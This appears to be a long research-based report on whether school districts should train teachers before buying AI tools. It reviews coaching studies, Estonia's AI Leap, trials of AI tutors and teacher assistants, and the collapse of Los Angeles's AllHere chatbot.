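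AI may also be a better teaching tool than Peru's laptops, because a good AI tutor could supply the practice in mathematics and language that they did not. The modest effect in Sumner County's trial of Coursemojo is one early sign that this is possible, but a school would still have to find time for students to use the tutor. Cueto and colleagues note that technology has improved results in developing countries mostly when programmes combined it with guided learning and extra teaching time, for example after school. They suggest that AI might help provide more personal instruction within ordinary lessons, and call for research on how.

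An unfinished product is a bigger worry with AI than it was with iPads, because an AI vendor can change the model behind its product at any time, while Pearson's curriculum stayed the same once it was complete. Training teachers on the details of one product therefore loses value faster. Teachers gained little from learning where to tap on a particular Pearson screen in 2013, and the same will be true of anyone whose AI training covers only one company's menus.

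The largest difference from earlier rollouts is that students and teachers can use AI without the district. Before the programme, Peru's rural schools had about one computer for every eight students, so children in schools that the lottery didn't select mostly went without. Students in a US district that doesn't buy a chatbot can still use the ones on their phones. Researchers in Peru could compare schools that had the technology with schools that didn't, but this is hardly possible for AI in American high schools. They can compare only schools that provide AI, or teach about it, with schools that leave students to use it on their own.

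Cuban worried that schools would buy computers and teachers would ignore them. In Peru, a laptop that stayed in its case cost $200 but did the child no harm. Districts can also waste money on AI licences that nobody uses, but AI adds another risk, which is that students may learn less because they use it a great deal. The laptop studies provide little evidence about that risk, apart from the minutes of reading that Mooresville's students gave up.

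## Whether teacher training works, and whether it can come before the tools

The case for training staff first holds only if training changes how people teach and a district can provide it before buying a platform. The best evidence on whether training changes teaching comes from studies of coaching that did not involve AI and ended years before ChatGPT appeared.

### What coaching achieves

*The Effect of Teacher Coaching on Instruction and Achievement* (Kraft, Blazar and Hogan, 2018) pooled 60 studies of programmes in which a coach watches a teacher's lessons and gives one-to-one feedback, usually every couple of weeks for a semester or a year. Most of the studies were American, and 56 were experiments. Outside observers rated the lessons without knowing which teachers had a coach, so teachers' enthusiasm could not inflate the ratings.

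On average, coaching improved teaching by 0.49 standard deviations and test scores by 0.18, a little more than Mooresville's gain in mathematics. The gain was 0.12 on state tests, which cover far more than the skills a coach works on. Journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect, and correcting for this lowered the estimates to 0.34 for teaching and 0.14 for test scores.

The gains shrank as programmes grew.

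| Coaching programme | Effect on teaching (SD) | Effect on test scores (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Fewer than 100 teachers | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 100 teachers or more | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Florida, statewide, more than 2,300 coaches | – | 0.01 to 0.03 |

The small programmes generally had a few coaches working with teachers who had volunteered. A large programme has to find hundreds of good coaches and work with teachers who would rather not be coached. Kraft and colleagues suggest that coaching may be best reserved for willing teachers and committed schools. A district that wants all its teachers ready before it buys anything is attempting a large programme.

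Other kinds of training have done worse. Several large trials cited in the review found little benefit, including two federal ones led by Michael Garet of the American Institutes for Research. In the first, second-grade teachers in 90 schools had a year of training in how to teach reading, some with a coach. They learned more about reading instruction and changed one of the three practices the training promoted, but their students' scores did not rise significantly. In the second, fourth-grade teachers had 93 hours of training in mathematics. They also learned a good deal, but their students' scores did not improve. Most AI training so far has been much shorter.

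One reason may be that teaching has to improve a lot before test scores rise noticeably. Across the studies that measured both, a one standard deviation improvement in teaching went with a rise of 0.21 standard deviations in scores, though that estimate is imprecise. At that rate, a course that improved teaching by a respectable 0.1 standard deviations would raise scores by about 0.02, too little for a district to notice.

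In the review, programmes with more hours of coaching did no better than those with fewer, and 16 of the studies involved ten hours or less. This suggests that a district need not wait years to benefit from training, though the evidence is weaker than the main results because the hours were not randomly assigned. Coaching tied to a particular subject raised scores by 0.20, compared with 0.07 for coaching in general teaching skills. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, a coach who helps English teachers rework their essay assignments will probably achieve more than a general course on AI.

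Coaching is expensive, at $3,300 to more than $5,200 per teacher in a 2012 analysis of three schools. The 0.10 gain from large programmes is about the same as the 0.09 gain from Sumner County's AI reading tool, which was measured in a weaker study, so test scores alone don't show that a district should choose coaches over software.

### Training in AI

Research on AI training for teachers is much thinner. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, searched more than 800 papers and found only 20 with strong causal evidence, very few of them about teachers. By November the count had reached 52, according to AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), but studies of AI that students use had grown fastest. The earlier review's main findings on educators concern the effects of AI tools, not the effects of courses about AI.

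Teachers' use of an AI tool can decline when they receive it and little else changes. In an English trial in autumn 2025, researchers encouraged some teachers to plan lessons with Aila, an AI assistant from the publicly funded Oak National Academy, and asked others not to use it. The trial involved 464 teachers in 108 schools. The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* reports that, despite the time saved, use of Aila declined over the ten weeks, and fewer than one in five teachers felt that it had meaningfully influenced their teaching. An earlier trial with ChatGPT found the same decline. Neither trial compared trained with untrained teachers, so it's only a guess that more support would have kept teachers using the tools.

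The closest thing to a measure of classroom effect is a spring 2026 survey of 5,000 students aged 13 to 19 in ten European countries, run by ThinkYoung, a think tank that studies young people. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's work with European schools, reports that 36% of students whose teachers gave no guidance on AI had it do their assignments for them, compared with 18% of those whose teachers did give guidance. But students who notice and remember their teacher's guidance are probably also the ones who do their own homework, and giving guidance is simpler than changing a lesson.

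### Teachers who wrote their own rubrics

*Practitioner Voices Summit* (Demszky, Mah and Higgins, 2026) records what 61 mathematics educators from 22 states did at a two-day AI training in June 2025, and what they took away from it. More than 300 had applied. On the first day they discussed their values, heard short presentations on how language models work, and tried ChatGPT on problems from their own schools, such as writing a word problem that would mean something to students from Mexico. On the second day they drafted rubrics for judging whether an AI tool suits a task, describing good and bad performance on each criterion, and revised them after discussion. The whole-group sessions took five and a half hours, and a smaller group session took another three.

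Demszky and colleagues analysed rubrics from 55 teachers, which contained 211 criteria. Trustworthiness came up most often, in 27 teachers' rubrics, closely followed by accuracy and accessibility. One teacher wanted a tool that often admits it doesn't know. Twenty teachers wanted tools to save them effort, and 20 wanted students to keep struggling productively with the mathematics, but these aims can easily conflict. Only one teacher mentioned privacy. The researchers think the others assumed that their district had already dealt with it, which is a good reason for a district to make sure someone has.

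Trying the tool changed some minds. Carwai, who teaches eighth grade, arrived thinking that AI could make up for gaps in a teacher's knowledge and left thinking that "you actually need to be more of an expert to use this tool". Carwai also noticed that a colleague who wrote longer, more conversational prompts got quite different results. Another participant, John, complained that ChatGPT had made up the wages in a problem about the gender pay gap. Sarah, a colleague and fellow sceptic, suggested asking it for real data. John tried this, got some general pointers to sources, and decided that a good tool should name its sources without being asked, a standard he could apply to any product.

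Laura, an elementary teacher, had been "honestly terrified" of trying an unknown tool but went home willing to experiment. Interviews several months later suggest that some of the change lasted. One instructional coach was using AI almost every day and helping lead training for colleagues, and Carwai had repeated one of the activities at school.

The study did not measure whether anyone taught differently or whether students learned more. The researchers interviewed only seven people afterwards. Participants had chosen to come, and about three-quarters rated themselves as not sceptical of AI before the event. The Gates Foundation paid for the work, and one of the three researchers has since joined Anthropic, though the summit used none of its products. Still, the summit showed that teachers can learn to judge AI tools in two days using only a chatbot and paper, and a district could copy most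 of the event without signing a contract.

### Training with and without a product

Some training needs no AI product, such as redesigning lessons and assessments, learning what a language model is, and agreeing when students may use one. Nearly all the evidence on coaching is about this kind of training, which helps the case for starting before any purchase. Some districts already do this. One district leader told Dusseault and colleagues that the district was taking time to "upskill lots of people" before making purchases it might "regret a year from now".

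Education First, a consultancy, runs an academy that helps districts settle two or three questions about teaching before they try or buy any tool. In its *Three Moves to Sharpen Your District's AI Strategy This Year*, Katelyn Schoenhofer, who works on AI for the public schools in Wichita, Kansas, says that the district started with a solution and then looked for problems, but now starts with the problems. Other districts learned to tell vendors "no for now". Education First is describing its own service and reports no results for students, but unlike most AI workshops, the academy trains the people who choose products.

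Teachers also need a chatbot to practise on, and they can use a free one. Education Week reported in November 2025 that OpenAI offers teachers a version of ChatGPT with privacy protections and prompts written for schools, free until June 2027. The Stanford summit used ChatGPT to teach people how to judge AI in general, which is the best use of a free tool. Teachers can practise on invented student work, so they don't have to share real records. The main problem is that a company offers a free product partly in the hope that people will come to depend on it, and a district that trains everyone on one free assistant has half chosen its platform.

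When training covers a product the district has bought, teachers can use what they learn the next morning. In the coaching studies, programmes that also gave teachers lesson materials seemed to improve teaching more, although that result is not quite firm. A teacher who has to use a particular reading tutor needs to know how it groups students and what its reports mean, and no general course will cover that. But the vendor often supplies the training as part of the sale. For example, OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries* describes a package for governments that combines access to ChatGPT with teacher training and certification. Such a course is unlikely to spend much time on lessons that go better without ChatGPT.

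Some AI tools can also train the people who use them. Fesler and colleagues found that tools which give human tutors regular automated feedback can improve both their teaching and their students' results, especially among less experienced tutors. Ordinary coaching is expensive and hard to expand, so an AI coach that worked as well for classroom teachers would be a good reason to buy early. But the evidence so far is about tutors, whose sessions are simpler than a class of 30. Teachers also don't seem to be asking for AI coaching, since only six of the 211 criteria from the Stanford summit treated AI as a possible way to improve the teacher.

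A district can therefore do most of the training before it buys a platform and cover the product's own features afterwards, but it should not leave too long a gap. Only five of the 60 coaching studies followed up with teachers in a year after the coaching ended, and their results were mixed. Teachers who learn to use an AI tutor in 2026 but don't get one until 2028 may well have to start again.

### Estonia's AI Leap

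Estonia has tried starting with teachers and then moving to students in a nationwide programme called AI Leap. It is named after Tiger Leap, which put computers and the internet into every Estonian school in the 1990s. In its pilot year, AI Leap covered all 154 upper secondary schools, with about 4,900 teachers and about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. The education ministry and private partners such as the telecoms company Telia split the year's €4 million cost equally.

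Estonia planned from the start to train teachers by autumn 2025 and give students access to AI tools after that, according to the Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*. From August 2025, every upper secondary teacher could get free premium accounts for ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Schools set up groups in which teachers compared what worked in their subjects. Students got access in late January 2026, about five months after teachers.

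Part of that gap was accidental, because Estonian schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in lessons until parliament changed the law in December 2025. Students would have had to wait even if their teachers had been ready in September. The students' application is based on ChatGPT, but when a student asks for an essay, it replies with questions about the task. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* describes how the ministry, researchers at the University of Tartu and OpenAI adapted it for Estonian schools.

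Estonia's order of events does not quite match what American supporters of training first have in mind. Estonia agreed a partnership with OpenAI in February 2025, six months before the teachers' programme began, according to Fintech Baltic (2026). It was also negotiating with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and planned to test ChatGPT and Gemini over the summer, according to AI Leap's *For whom and when*. So Estonia chose its suppliers, trained its teachers on their products, and then gave students access. This is good evidence that a country can train teachers before students start using the tools, but it doesn't show whether training can come before buying them.

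Apolitical reports that 71% of teachers had activated their accounts for the tools by March 2026, up from 59% in December, and that weekly users rose from 1,456 to 3,523. The last figure is slightly more than 71% of the 4,900 teachers, so it may double-count those who use both assistants. In a survey of 828 teachers at the end of the first year, 794 used AI at work, and those who estimated their time savings reported an average of 1.8 hours a week, according to Park. About five in six teachers did not take part in the survey, and the most enthusiastic users were probably the most likely to answer.

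Students have been slower to use the application. By March, 7,700 of the 20,000 students had activated accounts, and just under half of those used it each week, or fewer than one student in five overall. Kristina Kallas, the education minister, said in May that about half of the students were using it. The 900 or so students who tested it in autumn 2025 liked being asked questions, but after the launch it scored only 3.07 out of 5 for satisfaction among 182 people who rated it. Students who are used to getting answers from ChatGPT may find the questions annoying, which could mean that the application is working as intended.

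Nobody knows yet whether Estonian students learn more with the application. The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial of it with Stanford University and OpenAI, with results due by the end of 2026. OpenAI is therefore helping to test an application built on its own product, although its November report recommends that governments commission independent evaluations that suppliers cannot veto. The trial also won't show whether starting with teachers helped, because all 154 schools did so and Estonia has no others to compare them with.

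Training teachers first has not removed the strain on them. AI Leap commissioned a risk assessment from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, and one of the 12 risks it listed is that the application may add to teachers' workload and leave them too tired of change to carry it through. In Education Technology Society's podcast *Is Estonia leading the world with school AI?* (2026), Emanuele Bardone, a researcher at the same university, explains why other countries may find the programme hard to copy. Size must be part of the reason. Los Angeles has about five times as many teachers as AI Leap, and Estonia needed agreement from one ministry, while the United States would need it from thousands of school boards.

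### Which parts of training last

Some AI training is out of date within a year. Teachers who learned to word prompts carefully in 2023 have little use for that skill now, because newer models work well with plain requests. Lessons on spotting a chatbot's mistakes also go out of date. One rubric from the Stanford summit required correct mathematics every time, and today's models come much closer to that than the ChatGPT those teachers tried in June 2025. A session on catching wrong sums would already seem dated, and it might leave teachers too confident about the errors that remain.

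Subject knowledge lasts much longer. Carwai's point about expertise holds however good the models get, because a teacher who doesn't understand a proof cannot tell whether a tool has explained it well to a 14-year-old. Teachers will also still need to ask whether a task leaves the thinking to the student and know which records they may not put into a chatbot.

Some redesigned assessments stay useful longer than others. A teacher who replaced essays with slide presentations in 2023 gained little, because chatbots can now make slides too. Talking to students about their drafts, or having them write in class, remains useful even as models improve. Training in assessment should therefore explain why a task works, so that teachers can change it themselves when new models come out.

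This suggests spending most of the money on subject teaching and assessment, with an hour or two each term on what the tools can now do. Free tools are good enough for these short sessions.

### Who pays for the training

AI companies pay for much of this training. The largest American example is the National Academy for AI Instruction, a training centre the American Federation of Teachers set up with $23 million from three of them. Microsoft promised $12.5 million over five years, OpenAI $10 million, including $2 million in technical help, and Anthropic $500,000 for the first year. When the union announced the academy in July 2025, it said it hoped to train 400,000 teachers, about one in ten, over five years.

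That comes to less than $60 a teacher. At the costs in the coaching review, the same $23 million would pay for a year of coaching for 4,400 to 7,000 teachers. The academy can afford workshops and online courses on this budget, but that kind of training has the weakest record and would have to be unusually good to change much in classrooms.

Critics worry more about who is paying. They argue that the companies are buying future customers and the goodwill of a union that might otherwise have opposed them. Philipp Kann complains that technology companies often run teachers' AI training. His complaint applies less strongly here, because the union runs the academy and the companies only fund it. The three funders are also rivals, which gives the academy some protection against favouring one product. But all three do better if schools use more AI, so pressure from them would show up in what the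 courses leave out, such as a session on when to switch the tools off.

Randi Weingarten, the union's president, has defended the arrangement by saying that nobody else was offering to help and that the union approached the companies first. The union has since won privacy terms from Microsoft and Anthropic, which districts can enforce. It might not have made these gains if it had refused to deal with the companies.

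The claim that nobody else would help is weaker. The companies' $23 million comes to $4.6 million a year, and districts' federal Title II-A money is more than 400 times that. Districts would have a harder time hiring people who know both AI and teaching and don't work for a vendor, and the academy may be useful mainly for training some of them.

AI companies now emphasize the need for trained teachers. OpenAI's *Closing the AI guidance gap in education* argues that teachers become more important as AI becomes more capable. That may be right, but the argument also serves OpenAI's interests, because its product sells better in schools where staff are comfortable with it. A district can use the academy's free courses and still decide what its teachers most need to learn. It should also ask the academy for evidence that lessons changed afterwards.

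## What students and teachers gain or lose while a district waits

Supporters of buying now say that students lose out every month a district spends training staff first. Students lose only what the tools would have taught them in those months, and teachers lose only the time the tools would have saved them. Researchers have begun to measure both losses.

### The Stanford review

Most research on AI in schools reports positive results, which is a reason to treat it with caution. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 papers that each pooled earlier studies of AI in education. All 39 reported positive results, and the auditors found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed.

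Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University were much stricter in their November 2026 review. From a collection of 1,686 papers, they kept 52 that could test cause and effect. Of these, 42 studied AI that students use and 12 studied AI that educators use, including two that studied both.

The review concluded that students are more likely to learn when AI explains material or guides their practice than when it does the work for them, but neither use helps consistently. Among newer papers on AI as a study aid, it cites nine that found an immediate gain and four that found none. Most students in the newer papers were at university, and only five of those papers studied students in American schools. The review found no evidence on whether gains last.

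### Students with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) is the most cited warning about AI and learning. It reports on four 90-minute mathematics sessions held for nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised, and then they sat a closed-book exam on similar problems. Some classes practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others used OpenAI's GPT-4, either through a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT or through a restricted one that gave hints instead of answers. Teachers had written out the solution to each problem and the mistakes students usually make for the restricted chatbot to use.

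Students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook classes in practice but 17% lower in the exam, a loss of about 0.2 standard deviations. Students with the restricted chatbot scored 127% higher in practice and about the same as the textbook classes in the exam. The plain chatbot got the practice problems right only 51% of the time, but its errors do not seem to explain the loss. Students most often asked it "What is the answer?", and Bastani and colleagues think they used it as a crutch. The students did not notice that they had learned less. In 2026, the OECD similarly concluded from the wider research that gains made with AI often disappear or reverse without it, according to Stanford's *AI is in nearly every classroom*.

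The restricted chatbot in the Turkish trial did much less harm than the kind students already have on their phones, which could be a reason for a district to buy one. But students who used it did no better than those who used a textbook. Two staff members also watched each session to make sure that students opened nothing else. Nobody does that at home, where students would still have the plain chatbot even if the district bought a restricted one.

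But an unrestricted chatbot can help students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They let some of the students use AI and provided GPT-4o. Those students scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the rest on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and were still 0.21 standard deviations ahead a week later. The gains lasted for students who had asked the AI to explain things and faded for the few who had let it write for them. Students chose how to use the AI, though, so other differences between them may explain this pattern.

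Everyone in that experiment had the same amount of time, whereas students can choose how long to spend on homework. In a Brazilian trial that Walker and colleagues summarise, 85 business students prepared a presentation with or without ChatGPT. Those with it reported spending 3.2 hours on the task, compared with 5.8 for those without it, and did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. If students use AI to finish early, they may end up knowing less even if it explains things well. A contract does nothing to change that, but a teacher might by giving them a fixed time in class.

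### The tutor few students talked to

Only a few trials have tested the kind of product that districts buy. The one closest to an American district's decision ended this spring. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the nonprofit Khan Academy, for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Khanmigo launched in 2023 with GPT-4, and it asks guiding questions and withholds answers. One or two grades in each school were randomly assigned to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their daily remedial math sessions. The other grades continued their usual sessions, which in most schools used other software without a chatbot.

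In a randomized trial of Khan Academy, students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations a year more than the others. The difference was about 0.08 in the second year, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 53rd percentile. Sal Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, prefers the figure of 0.14, the implied effect on students who took part for the whole second year.

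But Oreopoulos and Low estimate that Khan Academy's exercises would have produced similar gains without any AI. Nearly every student tried the tutor, but few kept using it much. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, while four in ten were bare answers to the tutor's questions. Students also asked it for jokes and for an essay unrelated to mathematics. The whole programme was good value at about $15 per student per year, but a district that kept the daily practice and delayed buying the AI would probably have lost very little.

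Students used another AI tutoring program even less, averaging two to five minutes a week when their schools expected two 30-minute sessions, according to LA School Report.

The same district also hosted a cleaner test of what AI adds. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos and colleagues gave thousands of middle-school students the same mathematics software, with or without an AI tutor. Students with the tutor worked more slowly and answered more accurately, but a week later they did no better overall. Walker and colleagues summarise this trial and several others from schools:

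| Place and year of paper | Students | What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, 2026 | 6,997 in grades 6–8 | Mathematics software with and without an AI tutor | No overall gain a week later |
| Sierra Leone, 2026 | 1,423 in grades 7–8 | Google's Gemini in half of mathematics lessons for eight weeks, against ordinary lessons | Mathematics up 0.26 SD |
| Taiwan, 2026 | 770 in high school | A GPT-4o programming tutor that adapted the order of problems, against the same tutor with a fixed order | Unaided exam up 0.15 SD |
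| Germany, 2026 | 241 in grades 7–9 | GPT-4o with added study prompts, against standard ChatGPT | No gain in knowledge |
| United States, 2026 | 58 in high school | An AI-adapted textbook with quizzes and feedback, against a plain digital one | Higher scores at once and 3–7 days later |
| Texas, 2025 | 2,771 in grade 6 | Coursemojo, against ordinary English lessons | Higher state test scores, but no difference on a second test |

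How much AI helps depends a lot on what the comparison students had. The largest gain came in Sierra Leone, where the comparison was an ordinary lesson and teachers set the objectives and led discussions around the AI. In Tennessee, the comparison students already had good software, and the AI produced no overall gain. In the German study, students did as well with an ordinary chatbot as with one that had added educational prompts, which should worry anyone selling such prompts on top of somebody else's model. In a 2026 trial with 199 American college students and GPT-5, those who got the answer and an explanation immediately learned more than those whom the chatbot first led through encouragement and hints.

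### Time for teachers

In a 2025 Gallup survey, teachers who used AI at least once a week estimated that it saved them 5.9 hours a week. Estonian teachers in the AI Leap programme reported saving 1.8 hours a week. Both figures come from teachers who chose to use AI and were guessing how long their work would have taken without it.

The Education Endowment Foundation, which pays for trials in English schools, funded a better measurement in summer 2024. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) studied 259 science teachers in 68 schools. Half the schools, chosen at random, got ChatGPT and a guide to using it. Teachers in the other schools agreed not to use generative AI to prepare lessons for 11- to 13-year-olds. In the last five weeks of the ten-week trial, the ChatGPT teachers spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing those lessons and the others spent 81.5, a saving of 25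 minutes, or 31%. Teachers still reported their own time, through online diaries and surveys, according to Educate Magazine's *Announced today*, but the comparison group meant that nobody had to imagine a week without AI.

The saving would have been larger if teachers had used ChatGPT for all their classes. But a teacher would have to spend 19 hours a week on preparation to save 5.9 hours at the same rate. Time saved on grading and emails may explain some of the difference, and optimistic estimates probably explain some too.

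NFER, the foundation that ran the trial, asked teachers to use ChatGPT 3.5, then the free version. The teachers saved their 25 minutes with that and a guide, so a district can delay a large contract without losing that time. Newer models might save more, although teachers would still have to check the output.

It is less clear whether students benefit from the saved time. A panel of teachers who did not know how the lesson materials had been made found no difference in quality, but the Education Endowment Foundation's *Teachers using ChatGPT* warns that the panel saw only a limited sample. Teachers mostly used the time for other planning and teaching, or worked less. Working less may still help students if it persuades good teachers to stay, but the trial was far too short to show this.

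### When teachers' AI reaches the classroom

Alp Sungu, one of the researchers behind the Turkish chatbot trial, has since studied teachers with Lira and Duckworth. In spring 2025, they gave some of the 193 teachers at a private chain of Turkish schools a GPT-4o assistant built around the national curriculum. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* compares their students' motivation and exam results with those of the other teachers' students.

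Students whose teachers had the assistant enjoyed their courses less and found them less interesting and less important, though nobody had told them about the AI. Their motivation was 0.11 standard deviations lower. Average exam scores did not change, but scores and confidence both fell among students whose teachers had weaker results beforehand. Teachers mostly had the assistant write lecture notes, exercises and exams, and accepted these with few changes. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treat AI material as a first draft while weaker ones use it unchanged, but the researchers did not watch any lessons, so they could not confirm this.

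FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* reports on a ten-week trial in private Turkish schools that compared teachers given a purpose-built AI assistant with teachers free to use whatever AI they liked. That comparison is close to a district's choice between buying now and waiting, and the students of teachers without the assistant did slightly better. A single trial in these schools can't settle the matter for American districts.

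AI has done better as an adviser to human tutors. In *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), Rose Wang and colleagues tested an assistant that suggests several replies for tutors to choose from during live online mathematics sessions. The two-month trial involved 900 tutors and 1,800 students from American schools with many poor families. Students whose tutors had the assistant were four percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic, and the gain was larger for students of less experienced and lower-rated tutors. The assistant's language model is now at least two years old. One of the researchers worked part-time for the tutoring company. Mastering a topic is also an easier target than a better score on a state test.

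Small pilots improved the product before that trial. Tutors in the first pilot complained that the assistant took more than 30 seconds to reply, by which time a child has probably moved on.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a seven-week British trial in which LearnLM, a Google model tuned for teaching, wrote tutoring messages for 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five schools. Expert human tutors checked every message before sending it and approved the vast majority. The students did at least as well as those who had human tutors alone, and probably better on new topics. Tutors sometimes had to step in when LearnLM kept asking questions after a student lost patience.

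Schools with human tutors may have the most to lose by waiting. But few districts provide live tutoring to most of their students, and an assistant for tutors doesn't require a contract for every classroom. For classroom teachers, the closest comparison is a trial with 874 American teachers, some of whom received AI summaries of how their students were doing on assignments. The students of teachers who received summaries started and finished more of the work, but their scores did not improve.

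### Costs of waiting

Schools that already use AI heavily without a contract may face the greatest privacy risk, but nobody has measured it well. According to Stanford researchers, a 2025 RAND survey found that 54% of middle and high school students used AI for school and 53% of English, mathematics and science teachers used it in their teaching. Since three-quarters of schools had no contract for AI tutoring last winter, much of this use must happen on consumer accounts. But the survey didn't measure whether districts had approved the use, how often teachers put students' records into personal accounts, or whether anyone was harmed as a result.

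Approved products also leak student data. In December 2024, hackers stole the records of tens of millions of students from PowerSchool, whose software many districts had bought to store those records. A contract gives a district someone to sue and a right to be told about a breach, but it also puts many children's records in one place.

The best-measured harm from unsupervised AI is to learning. Walker and colleagues summarise a study of 3.2 million student interactions with ALEKS, a mathematics program that American students use from fifth grade through college. After ChatGPT appeared, older students spent less time on practice problems they could easily type into a chatbot than on problems built around graphs. When they later answered both kinds under supervision, their odds of getting the easily typed problems right had fallen by about 25% relative to the graph problems. For a student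 who used to get 70% of those problems right, that would mean about 64%.

Students' use of AI on their own is already causing this harm. But schools pay for ALEKS, and buying it did not stop students from taking its questions elsewhere. Buying a chatbot might not either. Teachers can move some practice into class or check it with a supervised quiz without waiting for a contract.

The claim that delay widens the gap between rich and poor students has little evidence behind it so far. Walker and colleagues found little evidence on whether AI narrows or widens such gaps, and trial results have been mixed. In Sierra Leone, stronger students gained more. The Turkish chatbots narrowed the differences between students during practice, but the differences returned in the exam. Tutor CoPilot helped the students of weaker tutors most, while the Turkish teaching assistant harmed the students of weaker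 teachers. A poor district that waits could miss a benefit or avoid a harm, depending on the product.

There is even less evidence that waiting costs students practice they will need later. In a three-day experiment with 179 American undergraduates, those who were better at prompting AI and checking its answers learned more with ChatGPT. These skills seem useful, but the experiment does not show that a district needs a platform to teach them. None of the 52 studies follows students into a job.

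Schools may also lose practice while they wait. Peru's newly connected schools gained more after five years than after one. In Hamilton County, the gain was 0.02 standard deviations in the first year and 0.08 in the second, when students practised more and schools had got used to the routine, though the difference between the two years could be due to chance.

### Gains from waiting

A district that waits will get a better model, but its students may not learn more. Today's models would get far more than 51% of the Turkish practice problems right, so students would copy fewer wrong answers. But if students learned less because they asked for the answer, a more accurate chatbot would tempt them to rely on it more.

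Better design could help more than a better model, and Khan Academy is redesigning Khanmigo. In January 2026, during the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy set Khanmigo to open automatically, but students messaged it no more than before. After the trial, it introduced a broader redesign that brings the tutor into students' practice automatically. A district buying Khanmigo today therefore gets a version that Oreopoulos and Low did not test.

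It is harder to tell whether waiting makes products cheaper. Running a model of a given quality costs much less than it did two years ago, but vendors don't have to pass the savings on to schools.

More evidence is the easiest gain to count. Over a nine-month review period, Stanford's count of strong studies more than doubled, and its count of studies of students in American schools rose from none to five. Walker and colleagues plan their next full review for spring 2027, in time for many districts' decisions about the following school year. That review won't answer everything, because researchers need years to find out whether an effect lasts, and vendors will have changed their products by then.

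Districts that wait can also learn from early adopters' mistakes. Districts that signed up early for Khanmigo paid for a tutor that Khan Academy's own leadership later described as "a non-event" for most students. A district that waited could learn this without paying for the tutor, but only because other districts had tried it first.

Based on what researchers have measured, students who go a year without a typical student-facing AI product lose about 0 to 0.1 standard deviations of learning, a range that covers both Khanmigo and Sumner County's reading tool. Good coaching for teachers during that year could make up for the loss, but a few workshops probably won't.

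## The risk that a vendor fails, raises its price or is hard to leave

A product that adds so little learning is worth buying only if its vendor stays in business, keeps the price down and lets the district leave. The best-known American failure is the chatbot that the Los Angeles school district bought from AllHere, a Boston start-up.

### How Los Angeles lost its chatbot

Joanna Smith-Griffin, a former teacher, founded AllHere in 2016. Its main product texted families to reduce school absences. In February 2023 the Los Angeles school district asked companies to bid on building a chatbot, Education Week reported. The district considered three companies, according to LAist's *Communities demand transparency after Ed, LAUSD's AI chatbot, fails*, and chose AllHere, which had little or no experience with AI. The contract was worth up to $6.2 million over five years.

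Alberto Carvalho, then the superintendent, launched the chatbot, called Ed, on 20 March 2024. Ed was supposed to draw on dozens of the district's systems, tell parents their children's grades and point students who were falling behind to extra work. The district planned to offer it to 55,000 students immediately and to everyone by the autumn.

On 14 June, less than three months after the launch, AllHere furloughed most of its staff and the district switched the chatbot off. Officials did not know until that day that the company was in trouble, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD shelves its hyped AI chatbot to help students*. The district owned the software but could not run the chatbot without AllHere's employees, who had been monitoring it. Families could still look things up by clicking through the portal that came with Ed. In July the newspaper struggled to find students or staff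 who had used any of it since the launch.

The district had paid AllHere $3 million by then, which officials said matched the work done, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Carvalho, who unplugged school AI chatbot, wants task force* (2024). The district stopped payment on a pending invoice and never paid the other half of the contract. Paying as AllHere finished the work limited the loss, but it could not make the first $3 million worthwhile, because the finished work was useless without the company.

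By September 2024 AllHere was in Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a company closes and a trustee sells its assets to pay creditors. On 19 November federal prosecutors charged Smith-Griffin with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft (U.S. Department of Justice, *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, 2024). They accuse her of defrauding AllHere's investors, not the school district, of nearly $10 million. She pleaded not guilty that December. In 2025 the court postponed conferences in the case three times so that the two sides could discuss a resolution, and by March 2026 the file showed no activity since the previous September (Keierleber and Moore, *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal*, 2026).

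On 25 February 2026 the FBI searched Superintendent Carvalho's home and office, and the Florida home of a sales consultant who had represented AllHere and had known Carvalho for years. *LAUSD Superintendent Carvalho Breaks Silence on FBI Raid of His Home, Office* (Blume, Winton and Mejia, 2026) reports that people who read the warrant confirmed it concerned AllHere. The school board put Carvalho on paid leave two days after the search, and he resigned on 21 June. He denies any wrongdoing. *Carvalho Resigns as L.A. Unified Superintendent Amid Federal Investigation* (Blume, 2026) reports that prosecutors had not charged him or the consultant when he resigned.

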